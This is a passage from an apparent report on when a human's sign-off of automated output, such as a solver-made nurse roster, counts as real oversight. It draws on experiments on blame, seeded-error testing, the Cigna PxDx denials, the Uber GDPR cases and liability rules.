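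Even 27% may overstate the effect of removing the AI. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, and some people change their answers whenever they repeat a question. These changes would sometimes raise the company's share and sometimes lower it, and each fall would count as a leak.

This experiment helps to reconcile the others. Participants who could blame an AI often did, and some of that blame shifted to people when the AI was no longer an option. After a real accident, the public may be angry at a solver for days, but an employer or a court eventually has to name a person or an organisation, and a signer is easy to name. The users in these stories had prompted the AI rather than signed off its work, so the results don't show how much blame a signer would receive.

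### What the person in charge feels

People who oversee machines also judge their own responsibility when something goes wrong. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty ten times. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. An AI had greyed out any of the six actions it classed as unsafe, so some people had all six available throughout and others had four, two or one. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they did, and they then rated how responsible they felt.

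People with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Having two options instead of six made no detectable difference, so a single alternative seems to have been enough to preserve the sense of responsibility. People with one option also saved the drone more often in the first nine rounds, because the option the AI left them was the right one. Restricting people to two or four options didn't detectably improve their decisions.

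Ratings of the AI developer's responsibility were about the same in every group, so the responsibility they no longer felt didn't pass to the people who made the system. Faas and colleagues report in their abstract that ratings of the AI itself didn't change either, but their detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one option and six options.

In Nyilasy's loan experiments, people who imagined working with an AI took more responsibility on themselves, whereas Faas's overseers took less. Nyilasy's experiments compared an AI partner with a human one, and nothing in the story limited what participants could do. Faas's study gave all participants the same AI and varied how much it left them to decide. Working with a machine may therefore increase a person's sense of responsibility as long as they still have a choice, and reduce it once the machine has made the choice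 for them.

A manager who signs off a roster is in a similar position to the group with one option, because the solver produces a single roster to approve or refuse. The overseers could also refuse, but they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, probably because refusing could not save the drone. A ward manager who refuses a roster can make a better one in minutes by swapping two nurses. But when no other nurse is free, refusing would leave the ward without staff, so the manager has hardly more choice than the overseers had. The signature would look the same in both cases, and none of the juror experiments varied how much choice the person had.

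## When is a sign-off only nominal, and who should answer then?

A *nominal sign-off* is an approval that an organisation formally requires but that has almost no chance of changing the outcome, even when the output is bad. For example, hospital software might publish a night roster at six o'clock whether or not the ward manager has signed it, or the approval screen might list the nurses' names but not their experience. To decide whether the manager deserves blame for the roster, the hospital needs to know what the signature could have changed.

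### Four conditions for a working signature

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has four things: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. They see oversight as mainly a way to reduce risk and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so a signer has to meet each condition well enough for the job.

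*Causal power* means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The ward manager has it if refusing the roster leads to a better one, for instance by swapping a new nurse with someone from orthopaedics. Sterz and colleagues contrast real options with pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. A manager whose refusals nobody reads therefore lacks causal power. An unattractive option can still be real, so a manager who could get an experienced nurse only by paying for agency staff still has causal power.

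*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. The manager needs to know how recently the nurses on acute medicine qualified and that the check ignores experience, but doesn't need to understand the solver. A manager who knows the staff personally may meet this condition even if the screen shows only names and a green tick, but someone covering from another hospital probably won't.

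A person with *self-control* can choose any available course of action and carry it through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues point out that oversight of a fleet of driverless vehicles will fail if the work is so dull that a normal person can't stay focused on it. A manager with forty rosters to approve at the end of a double shift may also be unable to concentrate, through no fault of their own.

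To have *fitting intentions*, meaning intentions that suit the role, the manager has to want to prevent harm and weigh it sensibly against other interests. A manager whose bonus depends on spending nothing on agency nurses has a reason to let a doubtful roster through. So does one who must write a report after every refusal but never after an approval. Employers can't give people good intentions by design, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying oversight work could make them more likely.

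A signature is ineffective if any one condition fails, but whether the signer is responsible depends on which one. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible, and that an effective overseer also needs fitting intentions. A manager who had the time, the facts and a spare nurse but didn't care enough to look is therefore responsible for the dangerous roster. A manager who never saw the nurses' experience is not responsible for missing it, but may be responsible for signing a statement that they had reviewed it.

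This is a philosophical argument, not an experimental result. Sterz and colleagues leave words like "sufficient" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of supervision. The conditions help explain why a sign-off is only nominal, but they don't show how much a particular sign-off achieves.

### What a signature is worth

The value of a signature is how much the expected loss would rise without it. This fits the definition of oversight that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes, in which effectiveness depends on how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

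Let *q* be the share of passed rosters that contain a residual error, *d* the signer's detection rate, *r* the chance that an objection leads to a safe roster, and *L* the loss when a bad roster goes into use. Signers also refuse some good rosters. Let *f* be the share of good rosters they refuse and *C* the cost of each such refusal. If nobody else changes their behaviour, the value per roster is

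*qdrL* − (1 − *q*)*fC*.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 900 plans that passed had a residual error. A signer who finds 60% of these errors and always gets them corrected prevents 12. If only a quarter of the objections lead to a correction, the same signer prevents three. If *r* is zero, the signer prevents none, however carefully they read.

A sign-off is nominal when *dr*, the chance that the signer stops a bad roster, is close to zero. A sign-off can also have little value because *q* is low, but that doesn't make it nominal. For example, an excellent manager working behind nearly perfect rules will hardly ever prevent any harm, so the sign-off may be a poor use of the manager's time.

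A signature can even do harm if other people take less care because of it. Suppose the hospital tests its rules less thoroughly when a manager signs the rosters, so that 35 in 900 rosters are dangerous when they reach the manager, whereas only 20 would be dangerous if nobody signed. A manager who finds 60% of the 35 lets 14 through, which is better than 20, but one who finds only 30% lets about 25 through, and the hospital would be safer without the signature.

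A hospital can estimate the parts separately, which avoids having to remove the signature and count the resulting injuries. Later incidents give some idea of *q*, and records of what happened after each objection give *r*. The detection rate is harder to estimate, and the figures organisations usually have are poor guides to it.

### What refusals and review times reveal

If managers refuse only one roster in a thousand, an auditor can't tell from that rate alone whether they are rubber-stamping, because two very different hospitals could report it. Suppose each hospital produces 9,000 rosters that pass the check, and the managers never refuse a good one. The managers at each hospital then refuse nine bad rosters, but those at one may have approved many more bad rosters than those at the other.

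| | Dangerous rosters | Found and refused | Detection rate | Dangerous rosters used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 10 | 9 | 90% | 1 |
| Hospital B | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 191 |

The refusal rate is the same in both cases, at nine in 9,000. An auditor can't use it to tell good signers from bad ones without already knowing how many rosters were dangerous. A high refusal rate is no better as evidence, because a manager can reach one by sending back good rosters. And if the manager phones the planner to fix a problem before giving a formal decision, the log will show an approval even though the review caught the problem.

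Review time is more useful, but only for ruling out a proper review. An approval can't have involved one if it took less than the minimum time a person would need to take in the work. That minimum may be short, since an experienced manager might spot the two new nurses within seconds. Any time beyond it proves very little, because the manager may have been on the phone while the roster was open on the screen, and people who look straight at a fault can still miss it.

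An average review time can come from a mix of careful reviews and instant approvals, but if the average is low enough, few of the reviews can have been careful.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, signed refusals to pay for tests and treatments. A system called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna would accept the procedure. If it wasn't, the system marked the claim for refusal, and company doctors signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

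The doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 refusals. In that time they could have given at most 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total, a five-minute review, so at least 99.6% would have had less than five minutes.

Unlike the ward manager, these doctors were signing refusals that resulted from a failed match. Still, each refusal followed the list exactly, so the doctor's job was to catch cases in which following the list gave the wrong answer. Nick van Terheyden's case was one of these. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

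Of the four conditions, the doctors seem mainly to have lacked epistemic access. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. Their incentives were also bad, because Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. Appeals would not have revealed most of the mistakes either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims the company was entitled to refuse. Refusing a claim after an individual review can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these tests. That is a reasonable argument for not having a doctor read every claim, but it doesn't justify telling patients that a doctor decided. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and rejected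 the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them.

In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of a lawsuit by patients against Cigna continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used the system. The judge held that the plans' wording could not be read to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the judge reasoned that, as alleged, doctors spending 1.2 seconds on a claim couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

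At that stage a judge has to assume that the patients' allegations are true. Three of the six patients lost the claims that concerned PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their cases and the patients offered none in reply. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the patients' claims broke federal benefits law. In August 2026 both sides were still questioning witnesses, and they proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the case can cover other patients (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). A trial would come later still, so the judge has interpreted the promise in the plans but has not made a finding about what the doctors did.

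### Measuring detection with seeded errors

Few organisations have review times as stark as 1.2 seconds. If a hospital's managers spend four minutes on each roster, the hospital can't tell from that time alone whether they would notice a dangerous one. It can test them with a *seeded error*, a known fault placed in the work on purpose to see whether the signer finds it. If the formal check is sound, the seeded roster has to obey every rule, because otherwise the check would reject it before the manager saw it. Somebody also has to withdraw the roster if the manager approves it.

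Suppose a manager finds none of 20 seeds. If the true detection rate is *d* and each seed is an independent test, the chance of missing all 20 is (1 − *d*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*d* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

So the one-sided 95% upper bound on the detection rate is about 14%. A manager whose true detection rate was 14% would miss all 20 errors about one time in twenty, and a better manager would do so less often. The upper end of a standard two-sided 95% interval would be about 17%.

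At a detection rate of 14%, the manager would catch fewer than three of the 20 residual errors in the thousand plans. The manager may still find some errors, since somebody who finds 5% of them would miss all 20 seeds about 36% of the time. To bring the upper bound on the detection rate below 5%, the manager would have to miss 59 seeds in a row.

Twenty seeded errors are much less informative if the manager finds some of them. If the manager finds ten, the 90% interval for their true detection rate runs from about 30% to 70%. If they find all 20, the 95% lower bound is 86%. Seeding can therefore expose a nominal sign-off, but it doesn't rank competent signers very well.

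If some seeds are harder to find than others, the calculation still puts an upper limit on the average detection rate, because the chance of missing every seed is even lower than if all were equally hard to find with the same average. It matters more that each seed is found or missed independently of the others. Suppose a manager finds everything on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth. If all 20 seeds arrive on the same day, there is a 10% chance that the manager will find none, despite a detection rate of 90%. The hospital should therefore spread the seeds over several weeks.

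The biggest assumption is that the seeded errors resemble the real errors that remain. Suppose they resemble only 60% of them. The manager might find all of the other 40%, so the upper bound on the overall detection rate rises from 14% to about 48% (0.6 × 14% + 40%). A perfect score would be equally hard to interpret if the seeded errors were all of one familiar kind.

It is difficult to plant faults that closely resemble real ones, because people can plant only faults they have thought of, and a hospital that has thought of a fault can usually add a rule against it. Human readers are most needed for the errors nobody has imagined yet. Past accidents and near misses are probably the best source of faults to plant, since they at least surprised somebody once. For a mathematical theorem, the equivalent would be a statement that a machine can prove but is slightly weaker than the announced result,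 like the one the Yang–Mills committee found.

Seeding 20 bad rosters into a batch of 200 would also make faults far more common than usual, and people find common faults more easily. The manager's ordinary detection rate may therefore be lower than the test suggests. This makes finding none of the seeds stronger evidence that the sign-off is nominal, but makes a good result weaker evidence that the manager catches faults in ordinary work. At a more realistic rate of one seed in fifty, the hospital would need 1,000 rosters to use 20 seeds.

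A high detection rate measures only part of a signature's value. A manager may find every planted error and report it to someone who never acts on it.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, distinguishes between real and nominal human involvement. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company that adds a person to the process can argue that Article 22 no longer applies, so courts have to decide how much that person must do.

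The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this on 4 April 2023, in linked cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to see the data behind the decisions. Uber replied that people on its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after the software raised a suspicion. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown that this work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court looked for concrete cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent, but found none.

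The lower court had accepted Uber's account of its human reviewers, but the appeal court overturned that finding, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. WageIndicator reports that the court applied the same principle in the Ola case, that a company must make sure its oversight is meaningful rather than token. The law firm BDK Advokati, commenting on the Uber judgment, adds that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Such authority and competence come close to causal power and epistemic access.

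The court put the burden of proof on Uber, which holds the records. It also asked for evidence of what the reviewers did, not just that they existed. Evidence that the team had spoken to a driver and then confirmed the ban would presumably have helped Uber too, so the court wasn't simply counting reversals. That makes the test fairer than a refusal rate, which would penalise a company whose software was usually right.

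The drivers won access to information, but not their jobs. BDK Advokati reports that the court ruled for three of the four drivers in the Uber case. Enforcement was slow, and in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). Article 22 also protects only the person a decision is about, so it does not cover a patient harmed by a bad roster. A false theorem or a faulty program may not be a decision about anyone.

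Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it covers harms that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't, including harm to patients, provided the system counts as high-risk. Sterz and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring a minimum level of effectiveness, which means that merely assigning somebody to watch the system would not be enough.

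The obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The date for AI built into products already covered by safety law is 2 August 2028.

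Neither article sets a detection rate or requires anyone to measure one. A hospital could meet the design requirements with a clear screen and a working "refuse" button even if its managers caught almost no errors. A company in Uber's position could test its reviewers with seeded errors to show that they actually check what they approve, which would be stronger evidence than a job description or a screenshot.

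### Who could have prevented the error?

Legal tests of human involvement establish whether a person really took part, but not who should answer for the harm if nobody effectively did. One sensible way to compare the possible rules is to ask who could have prevented the remaining error, and how much money or effort that would have taken.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents, which act too often for anyone to approve each step. It proposes that people set rules and limits in advance, then inspect the results and revise the rules. When something goes wrong, the fault may lie in the specification, in its translation into a form the system can use, in the system's compliance with it, or in the later inspection, and a different party is responsible for each. A sound check largely removes failures of compliance,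 but any of the other three faults can produce the night roster.

| Why the two new nurses were alone together | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had thought of a rule about experience, but the manager had time, the facts and a nurse to swap | The manager |
| The same pairing had caused trouble before, and nobody added a rule | The hospital |
| The hospital asked for a senior nurse on every ward, but the software counted anyone above trainee grade | The company that wrote the rule |
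| The rules relied on a night coordinator whose post was vacant | The hospital |
| The manager had seconds to decide, or nobody to swap | The hospital |

**The signer.** Making the manager answer for every bad roster is appropriate only in the first row. In the other rows, it punishes someone who was badly placed to help and lets the hospital avoid writing better rules. Suppose a rule about experience takes two hours to write and test, while looking for inexperienced pairs takes a manager five minutes a night. The manager would spend about 30 hours a year looking and still miss some. If the manager bears all the blame, the hospital has little reason to spend the two hours.

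Holding the specification's author responsible puts pressure on the person whose corrections do the most good, because one repair to the specification protects every later roster. This works best for wrong rules, such as the one about senior nurses. It works less well for faults that no reasonable author would have foreseen, and for facts the author can't know, such as this month's vacancies. An author who is blamed for every omission may also add so many rules that the solver rejects good rosters. If an AI model wrote the specification, whoever adopted it has to answer for it instead.

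The hospital, as the deploying organisation, chose the solver, accepted its rules and decided how many rosters each manager signs. It also sees more than any signer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's results over time and change the system or the work around it. Somebody who reviews three months of rosters can see that new nurses end up together on acute medicine every Thursday, which a manager who sees one roster can't know. The hospital could have done something useful in every row of the table. In the first, it could have tested the rules by looking for dangerous rosters that they allowed.

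If only the hospital answers, the software company and the manager have less reason to be careful. The hospital can correct much of this itself. Nguyen and colleagues note that an AI system's developer and deployer can agree by contract how to share losses. The hospital can also discipline a manager who had ample opportunity to spot the problem and didn't look. The patient can do neither, which is a good reason for the patient's claim to start with the hospital.

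**Joint liability.** Suppose the patient's family wins £1 million, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the hospital, 30% on the software company and 10% on the manager. Under *proportionate liability*, each pays only its own share. If the company has gone bankrupt, the family receives at most £700,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the family can collect the whole sum from any of the three. This protects the family, but the manager could owe everything despite having only a tenth of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues describe a compromise that some American states use, in which only a defendant with most of the fault, typically 51% or more, can owe the whole amount, so here only the hospital could.

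American juries decide the percentages, and they might change them if they knew how much money was at stake. In the last part of their experiment, Nguyen and colleagues told some mock jurors about rules of this kind and showed them a live calculation of who would pay. The jurors rarely moved a party across a threshold. This is mildly reassuring, although the experiment was small and involved no real money.

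Nguyen and colleagues suggest full joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, so that victims don't lose out when jurors shift blame from the machine to them. If "use" covered the people who sign off the output, the ward manager could still owe the whole sum. The threshold version is safer for a signer. Colorado's 2026 law takes the opposite approach to discrimination claims about automated decisions, dividing fault between developers and deployers in proportion to their share.

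Based on who could have prevented the error, the best default is for the deploying organisation to compensate the victim and then recover what it can from the specification's author. The signer should share the fault only if all the conditions for responsibility were met. The case for blaming signers would be stronger if most errors that remain after the check were obvious faults that well-informed signers had ignored despite having plenty of time.

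### The case for one named person

Making an organisation pay doesn't guarantee that anybody inside it will feel responsible. Many people approved the change that mispriced Moonwell's token, but nobody seems to have been in charge of checking whether the price made sense. If a hospital required five signatures on each roster, each signer could assume another had checked acute medicine. If one named person answered for the roster, staff would know whom to call with doubts before the shift, and investigators would know whom to ask afterwards.

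Being named may also affect how people work. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who have to explain their decisions will try harder to understand them. They also warn that accountability can backfire, since someone who fears being unable to justify overriding a machine may let a bad output through.

One objection to naming one person is that it creates a moral crumple zone, in which that person takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that give people the responsibility for preventing harm but not the ability, and a named signer with no time and no alternatives is in that position.

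The danger is smaller if answering for an outcome is separate from being punished or blamed for it. Baum and colleagues defend what they call *strict moral answerability*, the view that a person who sets the terms on which an AI agent works should have to explain and respond to what follows, even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Who has to answer can seem a matter of luck, since two equally careful people may set the same rules and only one will have to face a grieving family. That would be hard to defend if the person were fined or dismissed, but it is easier to accept if their duty is to explain what happened and put it right.

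By that reasoning, the named person should be someone who can change the rules and the conditions in which people sign. In the hospital this might be the chief nurse, who can order a new rule, fill the coordinator's post and limit how many rosters a manager approves in an evening. The ward manager would still answer for anything they could see and change. In a small clinic, one person may do both jobs.

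The manager also needs protection when the hospital cites the signature in its defence after an accident. The Amsterdam court's approach to Uber would provide it. An organisation that relies on a signature should have to show that the signer could have changed the outcome. If the hospital's records show that the manager had ten minutes to approve forty rosters, or that the last three rosters the manager refused went into use unchanged, the hospital should answer as though nobody had signed.

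## What makes the person who signs look properly again?

A ward manager can have enough time, the nurses' records and another nurse to swap in, and still approve a roster that leaves two new nurses alone on acute medicine. Good working conditions let a signer catch the fault but don't make anyone look for it. Employers have tried threats of blame, special training, planted faults and redesigned screens. Many experiments on these remedies measure *commission errors*, in which people follow a machine's wrong recommendation. When work has already passed a check, the danger is an *omission error*, in which people miss a fault the check didn't flag. Several remedies reduce one kind of error but not the other.

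### Making the signer answer for the result

People who expect to have to justify a decision tend to take in more information before they make it. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in a simulated cockpit, where an automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response but missed a few, and sometimes gave wrong instructions. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer of the unannounced events and followed fewer of the wrong instructions than the other students did. This is the best evidence for accountability because it covers faults that the machine had not flagged.

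Expecting to justify a decision may not make people more careful in a hospital at night, when nobody is watching. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in past experiments a researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed nearby, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Wilkins had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared and scored differently, but there was no detectable difference in how ready they felt to justify their decisions. Believing that nobody is collecting data may also make people try less hard, which could explain some of the difference in play. The game had no hidden faults to find, so it didn't test whether people check work more carefully.

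Accountability affected professionals less than students. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on pilots in simulated flights with computerised cockpits, it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to double-check. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reported a more positive result with 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, unless they were held accountable. That experiment was mainly about people obeying bad advice.

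Blame is a poor incentive when more effort hardly improves detection. Suppose that a signer who reads for *e* minutes finds a share *m*(1 − exp(−*e*/τ)) of the residual errors. This is the earlier reading model with a ceiling *m*, the share that the signer could recognise with unlimited time. Let *q* be the chance that a roster has an error, *B* the blame for missing it and *c* the cost of a minute. A signer who cares only about blame and time stops reading when

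*m*·exp(−*e*/τ) = *c*τ/*qB*.

The left side is the gap between the signer's detection rate and the ceiling, so doubling the blame halves the gap. A manager who could recognise every fault and now finds 60% would find 80%. A manager who could recognise only 30% and now finds 27% would find 28.5%. If τ is five minutes, both would spend about three and a half more minutes on each roster, but the second would find hardly any more faults.

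Expecting a pass to excuse some of the blame can also discourage managers from objecting. Suppose a manager notices something odd and thinks there is a chance *p* that the roster is dangerous. Let *B* be the blame for approving a dangerous roster, and *C* the trouble of refusing a good one, such as awkward phone calls and explanations. If managers care only about their own position, they will refuse when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is nine times *C*, they refuse at any risk above 10%. If they expect the pass to excuse two thirds of the blame, the threshold rises to 25%, and they will approve a roster that they think has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous. Managers act on the blame they expect, even though mock jurors gave the machine's agreement little weight as an excuse.

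The hospital can lower *C* by asking managers to explain a random sample of their approvals as well as their refusals. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock that found accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know who the audience will be. A manager who knows the questioner dislikes agency bills can prepare a suitable answer instead of reading more closely.

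### Letting people see the machine fail

Warnings that a machine may fail have a poor record. Telling students to double-check didn't prevent their errors in the prescribing experiment. In *Automation*, Skitka reports a test of several stronger warnings on 144 students in the same kind of simulated cockpit. Some were told that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, some that they *must*, and some received an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The explanation reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of a possible six. No version changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

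Showing people a failure worked better than describing one. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that announced and diagnosed faults. Everyone heard that the aid might fail, but only half saw it fail, when it missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, and later missed three more.

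| | Warned only | Warned, and saw two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

The groups were tiny, and the first pair of percentages represents eight people out of ten and two out of eleven, but the difference is too large to put down easily to chance (*p* < 0.01). The two groups performed about equally on the second fault, presumably because the others had by then learned on the job, from the first fault, what the trained group had learned in the classroom.

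People seem to learn to guard only against the kind of failure they have seen. At the end of the test, the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse pattern in a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper. After being shown false diagnoses, trainees checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

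*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Skitka's results and the warned group's 80% fit that conclusion. But the other group's 18% suggests that the review is too pessimistic about omission errors, at least over a 100-minute test.

A sound formal check never fails at its own task, so the trainer has to show trainees a roster that satisfies every rule but would still endanger patients, and let them approve it before revealing what is wrong. The training is fairly short. Bahner's students practised with the aid for an hour, after a longer session on finding faults by hand.

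Seeing errors may also put people off using the machine altogether. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people create diagrams with an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. The more errors people saw, the less they used it. Errors on easy tasks did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. The study measured use rather than scrutiny, but a manager who lost faith in the roster check as a whole might go back to recounting rest hours, which would waste time without exposing any residual errors.

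### Planting faults in ordinary work

Seeded errors can keep people alert as well as measure how many errors they find. If people miss rare errors because they have stopped expecting them, seeding should help by making errors less rare. Becker and colleagues tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. In a block of 250 ordinary displays, 25 contained a T. The team added 50 more displays to the block. In one version, all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the block. In the other, half contained a T and all 50 came together in the middle. After each added display, students learned whether it had contained a T.

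With the extra displays, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no detectable rise in false alarms. They also searched about 8% longer before deciding that a display had no T. A later experiment indicated that the benefit came from making people think targets were more common, not from the feedback alone. But the experiment with T and O suggests that the extra displays mainly help people find targets that resemble the planted ones. A manager who keeps seeing planted pairs of new nurses may get better at spotting such pairs without getting better at noticing that the night coordinator's post is vacant.

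Airports have for years used threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, usually on 1% to 4% of bags. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat and immediately learns whether it was planted. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that screeners would otherwise get little feedback, because real threats are very rare.

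In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at one European airport. Screeners' scores on these images predicted how they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. So performance on planted faults can help predict performance on real ones, even though the images are imperfect. In an earlier study at another airport, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method, presumably because screeners can learn to spot signs that an image is artificial instead of looking for the weapon.

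A usable score took a lot of images. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the images weren't too easy. They consider this enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for someone's job. Their data followed the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

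*r*₂ = *kr*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁).

| Reliability | Planted faults per person | Rosters needed at one planted fault in fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 0.8 | about 170 | about 8,600 |
| 0.9 | about 390 | about 19,300 |

Someone who signs one roster a night would take nearly 14 years to sign 5,000. A hospital therefore can't fairly rank its managers this way, though it can still use seeds to remind them that faults occur. Airports can collect enough data because each screener sees so many bags.

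Neither study shows that planting faults counteracts the effect of an earlier pass on reviewers. Becker's students had no automated aid, and the airport's machines had no automatic explosive detection, so nobody in either study was checking something a machine had already passed.

### Answering before the pass appears

A hospital could ask the manager who signs to judge the work before seeing the check's result, so that the manager can't rely on it. Mock jurors were also more lenient toward a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. However, the manager may spend time on faults that the check would have caught anyway.

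People sometimes change their first answer after seeing an AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays, then saw an AI's heatmap and verdict and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). These figures combine different kinds of AI error, so they don't isolate cases in which the AI missed something. They also compare first answers with final ones, so they don't show whether people would have done worse if they had seen the verdict from the start.

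In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists classified mammograms, saw the AI's result and then revised their classification or their confidence. They changed classifications for various reasons, including that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. A passed check can't show the signer anything they overlooked, so its effect is likely to resemble these changes in confidence.

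*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the first judgement, the AI's result and the final decision, so that people can see when a right judgement was changed to a wrong one. When the formal check is sound, such a record also supports a stricter rule that every objection must be resolved on its own terms. For example, a manager may object that a roster leaves acute medicine with no experienced staff. Passing a check on rest hours doesn't address that objection, so the software can keep it open until somebody changes the roster or explains why the staffing is safe.

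If the hospital sends managers only rosters that have passed the check, they know that a roster has passed when it arrives, even if the green tick is hidden. Expecting a later check can also make people less careful, as people searched mammograms less thoroughly when they knew that software marks would follow. So as well as hiding the tick, the hospital needs to give managers a question that the check can't settle.

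### Prompts that require an answer

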